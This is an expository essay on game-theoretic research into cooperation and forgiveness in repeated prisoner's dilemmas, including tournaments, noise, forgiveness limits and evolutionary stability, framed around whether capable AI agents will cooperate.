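# Whether increasingly capable AI agents settle into cooperation and forgiveness

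## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as placing orders, negotiating a price or changing code, without a person approving each step. When many agents act in one place, the outcome depends on how they treat one another as well as on how good each is at its own task. Financial markets adopted automated agents early, and an early accident involving them was the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a collapse in US share prices that lasted about 36 minutes. In fourteen seconds of the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that time, but bought a net total of only about 200. *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, uses the crash as an example of what can happen when algorithms interact mostly with other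 algorithms.

Some people expect such trouble to fade as agents grow more capable. They think agents that reason well will cooperate wherever it benefits them, and will forgive a partner that has let them down because a feud would hurt both sides more than the original lapse did. This view raises the questions of whether capable agents cooperate when they can, whether they take back a partner that has defected, and under what conditions neither cooperation nor forgiveness survives. These questions can have different answers. For example, an agent could cooperate with a partner for a thousand rounds, then never do so again after that partner defects once.

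### Agents, dispositions and equilibria

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its capability is its skill at finding actions that serve those goals, whatever they are. A highly capable agent may therefore be generous, indifferent or hostile.

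An agent cooperates when it gives up something to benefit the other party by more than it loses, and defects when it declines to do so. Neither term implies praise or blame. Two companies that keep their prices high together are cooperating with each other, and their customers pay more as a result. Forgiveness means cooperating again with a player that has defected. Researchers usually measure it as q, the probability that an agent cooperates in the round right after the other player defects.

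A claim about cooperation can concern a disposition, which is what one agent tends to do, or an equilibrium, which involves the whole group. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. The distinction matters because agents can mean well even when the only equilibrium available to them is a bad one.

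In an example from Conitzer, two agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The quality of the whole is that of the worse part. Both agents care mainly about the whole, with a slight extra reward for being the one that supplied less. If both choose 100, each gets 111, but an agent that drops to 90 while the other stays at 100 gets 112. If both choose 90, each gets 101, and an agent that drops to 80 gets 102. Each further step down offers the same one-point gain, until both supply 0 and get 11 each. An agent that then raised its quality alone would get nothing. So although the agents want almost the same thing, the only pair of choices that neither can improve on by changing its own gives each about a tenth of what they would get if both chose 100.

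### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the conflict between individual and joint interest. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its name comes from a later story about two suspects who must each decide whether to testify against the other. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoffs and the letters game theorists use for them.

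| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that defection dominates. The same reasoning holds for the other player, which makes mutual defection the only equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

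The numbers are a convention, since any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. Most work on the repeated version adds the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the conventional numbers, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

Greater capability doesn't help the players here, because the more reliably each finds its best action, the more likely both are to end up with 1 point. For capable agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, the situation must differ in some way from this basic version. The most studied difference is that the players will meet again.

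Flood and Dresher encountered this at once. When they had colleagues play many rounds, the players seemed to become more cooperative over time. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak) recounts the reply of the mathematician John Nash, after whom the usual notion of equilibrium is named. Nash argued that the experimenters had tested a different game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can reward or punish each other for earlier choices.

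### Repeating the game

Let δ (delta) be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another round follows. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 means ten rounds on average. A player that gets x points in every round can expect x/(1 − δ) in total. δ can also represent the player's patience, because the arithmetic is the same if the game never ends but a point in the next round is worth only δ times a point now.

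If both players know that round 200 is the last, neither can respond to a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round 199 then brings no reward in round 200, so both defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. With a constant δ, this reasoning can't start because there is no known last round.

The simplest strategy that can hold cooperation together is grim trigger. It cooperates until the other player defects once, and then it defects forever. Suppose one player uses it. The other can cooperate throughout and get R in every round. Or it can defect, get T once, and then get P for the rest of the game, since after the first defection the best it can do is to keep defecting. Cooperation is at least as good if

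R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Postponing the defection doesn't change the comparison, because the expected future is the same from every round the players reach. So two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium when the probability of another round is at least one half. This condition is not demanding, since at the threshold the game lasts two rounds on average.

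Grim trigger never forgives. Tit for tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It is still strict as measured by q (q = 0), because it defects after every defection, but it cooperates again once the other player has done so.

Because tit for tat resumes cooperating once its opponent cooperates, a player can cheat by alternating. The player defects, cooperates for one round while being punished, then defects again, collecting T and S in turn. Tit for tat therefore has to deter only two kinds of cheat, one that always defects and one that alternates. Since tit for tat reacts only to the last move, its opponent is always in one of two situations: tit for tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. At least one of the opponent's best plans takes the same action whenever the same situation comes up, and the only such plans amount to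 always cooperating, always defecting or alternating.

A player that always defects gets the same from tit for tat as from grim trigger, so the threshold for deterring it is again 0.5. The alternating player gets T + δS over each pair of rounds, and the next pair comes with probability δ². Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, and therefore

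δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

The next table shows what each of the three plans can expect to earn in total against tit for tat.

| Continuation probability δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

In the middle row, where δ = 0.6, grim trigger would keep a self-interested partner cooperating, but tit for tat would not. Tit for tat's punishment is lighter because it lets the other player back in after one bad round, so the future has to count for more before the punishment deters. The size of the difference depends on the payoffs. Conitzer uses 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, and with those payoffs both thresholds are one half.

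Each threshold gives the condition under which two players already using the strategy have no reason to stop, but meeting it does not guarantee that players will adopt the strategy in the first place. Two players that always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ, and a repeated game with a high enough δ has many other equilibria.

Still, tit for tat might do well among strangers, because it loses little against a constant defector and gains a lot with another tit for tat player. With δ = 0.9, its expected score against a constant defector is 9 points, only one fewer than a second constant defector would get. Against another tit for tat player, its expected score is 30 points, where a constant defector would get 14. In a population of only these two types, tit for tat earns more on average as soon as more than one partner in seventeen uses it.

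### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for good strategies by having people submit computer programs to play the repeated game in two tournaments, whose results appeared in the early 1980s. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that chose at random, for the payoffs given above. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, the shortest program, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, got the highest average score. The second had 63 programs, whose entrants had seen an analysis of the first tournament and did not know how long matches would last. The announced chance of ending was 0.00346 after each move, which puts δ above 0.99. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited four traits, which Hilbe and colleagues list: it is never the first to defect, it answers defection with defection, it returns to cooperation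 when the other player does, and other players can easily understand it. It won by cooperating with its opponents, and it did not outscore any of them head to head. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came twenty-fourth because some of the other entrants had written programs that exploited easygoing opponents.

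In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving code from that tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally placed third, won about 31%. It behaves much like tit for tat, with extra rules for escaping from a run of mutual defection and for giving up on opponents that seem random or hostile. Luck therefore had some effect on which program won the original tournament but little on what type of program won, since programs that cooperated, retaliated and then forgave did well in the reruns too.

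The programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants knew how tit for tat had fared in the first tournament and designed their programs to resemble it or work well with it. Knight and colleagues then added newcomers to the field, drawn from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit for tat still won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer and about 75% with four. In *A new preprint*, a short account of the work, Knight (2025) concludes that the original field suited tit for tat unusually well and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

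A much larger tournament supports this. When all 272 strategies played one another, tit for tat was not among the top sixteen. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came sixteenth. Researchers had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it by automated training rather than by hand. The overall winner cooperated in about 76% of its moves, compared with a field average of about 63%, and the top strategies cooperated strongly with one another. But they cooperated less with lower-ranking opponents, and Knight and colleagues attribute part of their success to exploiting weaker strategies. These results suggest that reciprocity is sound as a general approach, but they give less support to Axelrod's further advice not to try to outdo the other player and to keep one's strategy simple.

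### The hopeful argument

The optimistic forecast about AI agents combines results like these with a claim about capability. The argument, which has both defenders and critics, goes as follows.

1. Many dealings between agents are repeated and mutually profitable. The same agents, or the firms and people behind them, meet again, and each gains more from continued cooperation than from continued defection.
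2. In such dealings, cooperative and forgiving strategies do well. They earn the reward for mutual cooperation round after round, and they lose little of it to feuds.
3. Capable agents find what does well. They may reason it out, learn it from experience, or come from a process of training and selection that keeps whatever succeeds.
4. So capable agents will cooperate with one another, and they will forgive.

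## Forgiveness: why it is needed and how much an agent can afford

The hopeful argument rests on the assumption that forgiving agents lose little to feuds or cheats. Their losses depend on how often cooperation breaks down by accident and how much a partner could gain by exploiting their forgiveness. For simple strategies, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate both losses.

Because q, the measure of forgiveness, is a frequency, researchers can compare it across people, programs and language models. Tit for tat has a q of 0. An agent that always cooperates has a q of 1, but it gives its partner no reason to cooperate. The useful agents fall between these two. They always answer cooperation with cooperation and sometimes answer defection with it too.

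Generosity and leniency are easy to confuse with forgiveness. A generous agent accepts a lower payoff than the other player's when mutual cooperation fails. An agent that forgives a constant defector gets a lower payoff in this way, and some strategies go further and fix the relation between the two players' scores. Many authors also call q "generosity", so a strategy that always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability q after defection is called "generous tit for tat". A lenient agent waits for repeated defections before retaliating. No single value of q describes a lenient strategy such as tit for two tats, because its reply depends on whether the defection is the first or the second in a row.

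### How one error becomes a feud

Noise is any error that turns an intended cooperation into a defection or makes it look like one, such as a failed payment or a message that arrives after the deadline. Suppose agents A and B both play tit for tat and have always cooperated, until an error turns one of A's moves into a defection. In the next round, B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A retaliates, while B copies A's cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs.

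That next error is equally likely to end the feud or deepen it. If an intended defection comes out as a cooperation, both players cooperate again. If an intended cooperation comes out as a defection, both defect until yet another error. Over a long game, the players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and each cooperates half the time. With the conventional payoffs, they average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, a quarter less than the 3 points for steady cooperation. In Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund points out that two players choosing at random would do just as well.

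Making errors rarer only delays the decline in cooperation between tit for tat players. If each move has a probability ε of coming out wrong, two players who start by cooperating each cooperate in round n with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]. At an error rate of 1%, this probability falls to 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100. At an error rate of 0.01%, it takes about 3,500 rounds to fall to 75%. Very reliable agents could therefore play tit for tat safely in a short relationship, but not in an indefinitely long one.

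Now let both agents forgive with probability q. If the other player's last move was a cooperation, an agent intends to cooperate and succeeds with probability 1 − ε. If the last move was a defection, the agent can end up cooperating in two ways. It may forgive and succeed, with probability q(1 − ε), or it may try to retaliate and fail, with probability (1 − q)ε. These add up to ε + (1 − 2ε)q. In the long run both agents cooperate at the same rate, a, which must satisfy

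a = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)[ε + (1 − 2ε)q].

Solving for a gives

a = [ε + (1 − 2ε)q] / [1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − q)].

When q = 0, this becomes ε/2ε, which is one half at any error rate above zero. The table shows how quickly the cooperation rate recovers as q rises.

| Error rate ε | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 1/3 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
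| 5% | 50% | 74% | 88% | 95% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 62% | 75% | 88% |

Most of the gain in cooperation comes from a small amount of forgiveness. At an error rate of 1%, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases cooperation by about 42 percentage points, while raising it from one third to 1 adds only about two. As long as q is much larger than ε, the share of cooperation that errors destroy is roughly ε/q. An agent therefore needs a q several times its error rate, but gains little from forgiving everything.

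### How much forgiveness is affordable

An agent can forgive up to a certain level of q and its partner will still do better by cooperating. A common objection is that forgiveness invites exploitation, and at every level of q it does give the partner less reason to avoid defecting, because the partner expects some defections to go unpunished.

The limit is easiest to find in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Consider the partner of a forgiving agent. If the partner cooperates now, it pays c. In return, the probability that the agent cooperates in the next round is 1 instead of q, a gain of 1 − q. The agent's cooperation is worth b, and the next round takes place with probability δ. The effect ends there, because the agent reacts only to the last move. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as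 defecting if δb(1 − q) ≥ c, or

q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives the same limit. If b is three times c and δ is 0.9, an agent can forgive up to 63% of defections without making defection profitable.

Errors lower the limit. A player that decides to cooperate actually does so with probability 1 − ε, and a player that decides to defect cooperates by accident with probability ε. So the decision to cooperate changes the chance of cooperating by only 1 − 2ε, and its expected cost is (1 − 2ε)c. Its expected benefit shrinks twice, once because the partner's own move may misfire and once because the agent's reply may. The condition becomes δb(1 − 2ε)²(1 − q) ≥ (1 − 2ε)c, which gives

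q ≤ 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε)).

Noise thus increases the need for forgiveness while lowering the limit on how much agents can safely forgive. The next table shows this limit for δ = 0.9 and the cooperation rate two agents reach if they forgive as much as the limit allows at an error rate of 10%.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | Limit on q, no errors | Limit on q, ε = 1% | Limit on q, ε = 10% | Cooperation at the limit, ε = 10% |
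|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 86% |

When errors are rare, the two requirements hardly conflict. Even at a ratio of 1.5, agents with a 1% error rate can have a q of 0.24 and still deter defection, which is enough for them to cooperate 96% of the time. The requirements conflict when errors are common and cooperation is only slightly profitable. At that ratio, once the error rate passes about 13%, the limit on q falls below zero and even tit for tat is too lenient to deter defection.

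For other prisoner's dilemmas, the limit follows from the two kinds of cheat that tit for tat has to deter: one that always defects and one that alternates. Take an endless game without errors, and the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against an agent that forgives with probability q, a constant defector averages 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q points a round. This stays at or below the 3 points for cooperating if q is at most one half. The alternating cheat gets 5 points when it defects. When it then cooperates, it gets 3 points if the agent has forgiven it and 0 if not, for a total of 5 + 3q over two rounds. Cooperating would bring 6, so q can be at most one third. The lower of the two limits applies, and in general it is

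q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) credits the formula to the Swedish researcher Per Molander, who published it in 1985. Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak later arrived at it independently. Both accounts treat q* as the best level of forgiveness as well as the highest safe one, because in a noisy game more forgiveness means more cooperation up to that limit.

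An agent below the limit can still lose to a defector. With q at one third and the conventional payoffs, a constant defector averages 2.33 points against the agent, and the agent averages 0.67, less than the 1 point it would get by defecting back. The defector also earns less than the 3 points it would get by cooperating. So the limit protects a forgiving agent only from partners that respond to incentives. It also works only if the agent has judged the situation correctly. With a ratio of 2, an agent that believes δ is 0.9 may set q at 0.44. If δ is really 0.7, the limit is 0.29, and the partner does better by defecting.

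The arithmetic also implies that if an agent's q is below the limit in a noisy game, its partner does best by cooperating in every round, even after the agent defects. Forgiving agents therefore give one another no reason to keep retaliating, although cooperation depends on their willingness to retaliate.

How forgiving an agent can be also depends on whose behavior it reacts to. Pal and colleagues compare agents that respond to how a partner treated them, how the partner treated others, or how anyone last treated them. In a group of 50 with b/c = 3, δ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of misjudging what others did, their formulas give a limit on q of 0.63 for agents that go by their own experience with the partner, 0.66 for those that go by the partner's reputation, and 0.04 for those that pass on whatever treatment they last received. The last limit is so low because a defector's punishment mostly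 falls on somebody else. An agent that can tell its partners apart can therefore be far more forgiving than one that can't.

### The 1992 simulation

Nowak and Sigmund wanted to know whether a population would arrive at this level of forgiveness without anyone calculating it. Each of their strategies had a value of q and a value of p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, 99 strategies had random values of p and q, and the hundredth was almost tit for tat, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. All began with equal shares of the population and played for the conventional payoffs. Each generation, strategies that earned more than average gained population share from the rest.

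At first the strategy closest to always defecting spread so fast, by exploiting strategies that cooperated too readily, that it seemed certain to take over. As those strategies disappeared, the defectors increasingly met one another and earned about 1 point a round. The players close to tit for tat had lost little to the defectors and earned much more among themselves, so they began to spread. They then gave way to more forgiving players, who spent fewer rounds retaliating against each other. The strategy closest to p = 1 and q = 1/3, known as generous tit for tat, finally displaced all others. According to Discover, the defectors dominated for about 100 generations, and generous tit for tat was firmly established after about 300.

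The researchers had not planned to include the near tit for tat strategy. They first ran the simulation with a random number generator that Nowak had written, and forgiving strategies won. Then they found that the generator was faulty and produced some strategies, including tit for tat, too often. With a correct generator, defection took over every time. After two weeks, they noticed that adding tit for tat as as little as 1% of the population reversed the result. Sigmund compares tit for tat to a police force ("it's good to have police but not to be police") because it makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

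A few generous players could not have succeeded on their own. Against constant defectors, a player with q = 1/3 averages 0.67 points a round, while the defectors get 1 point from one another. Tit for tat also gets 1 point a round after the first, so it can survive in small numbers until conditions improve. Generous players won this contest only after stricter players had reduced the number of defectors.

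Later work shows how much the outcome depends on which strategies are available. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* describe a similar simulation with 225 evenly spaced strategies, in which strategies with higher and higher q took over in turn until q stopped rising. If the strategy nearest to the best value is slightly too forgiving, defectors return, tit for tat drives them out again, and the cycle repeats. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves studied a population of constant defectors, near tit for tat players and forgiving players. They proved that, for q up to a limit, the forgiving players can drive out both other types, depending on the starting mix. With payoffs like Axelrod's, players with q somewhat above that limit can still outlast the defectors, but only alongside near tit for tat players. An agent may therefore be able to forgive more than its own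 limit if stricter agents around it keep defectors rare.

The limit also seems to hold in evolving populations where new strategies keep appearing at random. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated such populations playing a game with no fixed end. The populations spent most of their time near either a group of defectors or a group of generous tit for tat players with q between 0 and 1 − c/b, the limit derived above for δ = 1.

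### Other ways to repair an error

Generous tit for tat ends feuds by chance. After an error, the wronged player forgives with probability q in the next round, and if it doesn't, the other player may forgive in the round after that. If q is one third, a feud lasts two further rounds on average. Other strategies can repair an error on a fixed schedule if they also use the agent's own last move.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is at fault. It retaliates against an unprovoked defection, but if it has defected by mistake, it accepts one round of retaliation and cooperates. The table shows what happens when both players use the same strategy and player A defects by mistake. A's move comes first in each pair, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

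| Both players use | Round of the error | One round later | Two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C |

Under win-stay lose-shift, A defects again because its mistake earned T, while B switches to defection because it earned S. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. At an error rate of 1%, two such players cooperate about 97% of the time, the same as two generous tit for tat players with q at one third. Hilbe and colleagues report that when simulated populations can use any strategy based on both players' last moves, evolution often leads to win-stay lose-shift.

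The weakness of win-stay lose-shift is that it cooperates after mutual defection whatever the cause. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector collects T and P in turn. With the conventional payoffs that averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, but the defector gets its 5 points first, so defecting earns more than cooperating at every δ below 1. Win-stay lose-shift can sustain cooperation only where the rewards are larger. In the game with costs and benefits, b must be more than twice c, as Tkadlec and colleagues note, while tit for tat needs only b > c/δ. Win-stay lose-shift also exploits players that always cooperate, because if it defects against one by mistake, it earns T and keeps defecting.

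Contrite tit for tat avoids these problems. A constant defector gains nothing from it after the first round, and each player in the table ends up with one T and one S, so the player that caused the loss also shares in it. But contrition requires an agent to know that it was at fault. If A cooperates but B mistakenly sees a defection, B retaliates. A takes this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, which starts the same alternating feud as under tit for tat. Contrition therefore suits agents that can check their own actions, such as programs that keep reliable logs, but it doesn't help when the two sides' records differ. Generous tit for tat works with both mistaken actions and mistaken perceptions, because it doesn't depend on either player knowing who started the feud.

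### How people handle noise

In these models, strategies spread by earning more than others. People playing for money also have to guess why a partner defected. To test how they do this, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer, with a new partner for each game. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the group.

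The limit on forgiveness predicts the result at the lowest ratio, b/c = 1.5. With δ = 7/8 and ε = 1/8, the limit is just below zero, so not even tit for tat would make cooperation worthwhile. Fudenberg and colleagues found that always defecting is the only equilibrium at this ratio. It was also the most common strategy in that group and had the highest expected payoff. At higher ratios, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and people cooperated much more. The next table compares the calculated limit with players' behavior in the last four games of each session. The last column shows how much less the best cooperative strategy would have earned than the best exploitative one against the actual mix of players.

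| b/c | Limit on q | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Shortfall of the best cooperative strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 49% | 63% | 5.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 61% | 67% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 59% | 66% | 0.2% |

People overlooked about two-thirds of first defections whatever the ratio, which was far above the limit at a ratio of 2 and close to it at a ratio of 4. This comparison is rough, because the limit assumes a constant q and most of these players became stricter after a second or third defection. An exploiter could have gained the most at a ratio of 2, by opening with a defection and then playing a lenient strategy, and almost nothing at a ratio of 4. Players hardly ever took advantage of one another's leniency this way, perhaps because the gain was so small.

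Noise made people more patient. At a ratio of 4, they cooperated after 42% of first defections when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was 1/16 and 66% when it was 1/8. Fudenberg and colleagues define "forgiveness" as a player's return to cooperation after it has begun to punish, which is narrower than q. This rose from 19% without errors to 47% at an error rate of 1/16 and 32% at 1/8. Many participants explained afterward that they had put a partner's first defection down to error. Kindness doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since participants who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection.

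Most of the strategies behind these figures were lenient ones that look back two or three rounds, such as tit for two tats. Fudenberg and colleagues found little sign that people were forgiving at random, as generous tit for tat does. They found no one using win-stay lose-shift, although they had chosen the ratio of 4 to make that strategy an equilibrium. Win-stay lose-shift would have earned 25.4 points a game against the actual mix of players, compared with 29.7 for tit for two tats. Yet tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any of the groups, because a partner who knew about it could defect every other round without being punished. It did well because few people tried this. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists one repetition of the experiment, from 2016, and classes it as successful.

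Even at a ratio of 4, where forgiveness was most rewarding, an estimated 23% of players always defected, for an expected 21.0 points a game. About 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had almost no chance to learn what cooperation would have earned them. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation didn't make these players any more likely to cooperate in the next game.

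## When a cooperative and forgiving disposition lasts

Tit for two tats did well in the Harvard experiment because hardly anyone exploited it, but players could learn to exploit it. Any cooperative strategy faces this risk, and whether the strategy lasts depends partly on how "lasting" is defined.

Suppose everyone in a population uses strategy A, and let π(B, A) be what a player using B earns against A. In an equilibrium, π(A, A) is at least as large as π(B, A) for every alternative B. The two can be equal, in which case a player could switch to B without earning less. Evolutionary stability adds a condition for these ties. If B earns as much against A as A does, then A must earn more against B than B earns against itself. Users of B then earn less on average than users of A once they start meeting one another.

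Both definitions leave out chance, which sometimes lets a strategy with no advantage take over a finite population. If all N players earn the same and copy one another at random, each player's strategy has a 1/N chance of becoming the only one left. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no new strategy introduced by a single player has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it. A robust strategy can still disappear, but selection doesn't favor its replacement.

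### The folk theorem

Being an equilibrium is the easiest of these standards to meet, and a huge range of behavior in repeated games meets it. Each player can secure some payoff however hard the others try to hurt it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is P. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give every player more than its secure payoff can arise in equilibrium. The players follow a pattern of play that yields those averages and punish anyone who departs from it.

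The pattern needn't be fair. With the conventional payoffs, suppose A defects in every other round while B always cooperates, and both will defect forever if either breaks the pattern. A averages about 4 points a round and B about 1.5. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because B would get less by defecting.

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a dialogue by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, gives an extreme example. A hundred prisoners each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and every prisoner wants it as low as possible. They have no conflict of interest, yet a constant 99 degrees is an equilibrium if each prisoner sets the dial to 99, or to 100 for one round after anyone sets a dial too low.

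A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees for one round, but the punishment makes the next round a full degree hotter. Refusing to take part in a punishment cools the room by 0.7 degrees but brings on another round at 100 degrees instead of 99. So if the others follow the rule, each prisoner does best to follow it too, provided the chance of another round is at least 0.7.

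Many readers of the dialogue objected that nobody would punish a person for making everyone more comfortable, which is probably right as a prediction about people. The equilibrium only has to withstand one rebel at a time, and two prisoners who kept their dials at 30 would lower the temperature to 98.6 even if the other 98 punished them forever. One commenter also pointed out that a prisoner who sets the dial to 99 but never punishes does exactly as well as the rest while nobody rebels. The habit of punishing could therefore die out unnoticed, and the next rebel would go unpunished.

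We therefore can't predict much from the fact that cooperation is an equilibrium unless we can also explain which equilibrium players reach. More patience makes the problem worse, because it adds equilibria. Limiting players' memory doesn't solve it either. Among strategies that depend only on the previous round, *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* distinguishes five classes of equilibrium, including one of cooperators and one of defectors.

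Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, offer one way to choose among them. They consider a very large population in which strategies that earn more than average spread, players are extremely patient and errors are extremely rare. They ask which strategies could always repel an invasion of some fixed size, whatever mix of strategies the invaders used. Constant defection, grim trigger and every other strategy that doesn't forgive fail this test. After a single error, two grim players defect forever, so patient players lose almost everything they could have earned, while forgiving players recover. Win-stay lose-shift passes. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that any strategy that passes must cooperate, as long as it responds in the same way whichever of the two players made which move.

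This supports the hopeful argument because it favors forgiveness as well as cooperation. But it describes a limit in which agents are nearly perfectly patient and almost never make mistakes, and the population is too large for luck to matter.

### How tit for tat erodes

Tit for tat shows why luck matters a good deal in finite populations. The table gives the expected total from one match with the conventional payoffs and δ = 0.9.

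| | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

When everyone plays tit for tat, defection can't spread, but a player that always cooperates earns the same 30 points a match as everyone else. Selection therefore favors neither strategy, and the share of unconditional cooperators rises and falls at random, a process biologists call neutral drift.

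If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, a constant defector earns 14(1 − x) + 50x, or 14 + 36x. This exceeds 30 once x passes four-ninths. Defectors then spread, and the unconditional cooperators dwindle fastest because they get nothing from defectors. If enough tit for tat players are left, they can recover. Otherwise defectors take over, even though defecting against tit for tat always earns less than cooperating with it.

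Defection can erode in the same way. In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe a route back to cooperation through suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among constant defectors it also defects in every round, so it can spread by chance without selection against it. Then a player arrives that cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and copies its partner afterward. Its first cooperation leads the suspicious player to cooperate in the next round, and its second keeps the two from taking turns defecting. The new player earns 27 points against suspicious tit for tat, while the defectors around it earn 10 a match. With these payoffs, it gains ground once about a tenth of the population plays suspicious tit for tat rather than always defecting.

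Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that the problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes. Any such strategy has an alternative that differs from it only in situations the two never reach when they play each other. Both earn the same, so selection can't remove the second strategy if it enters the population. This undercut Axelrod's claim that reciprocity, once established, is evolutionarily stable.

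Errors change the result because they make every situation come up sooner or later, which removes the ties. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that a pure strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. A modified tit for tat meets this condition, but the plain version doesn't. In a long game with a 1% error rate, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.96 points a round against tit for tat, while tit for tat players average 2.25 against each other. Errors therefore give unconditional cooperators an advantage over tit for tat, whereas without errors they could spread only by drift. Since constant defection also meets Boyd's condition, errors can make cooperation stable without making it any more likely than defection.

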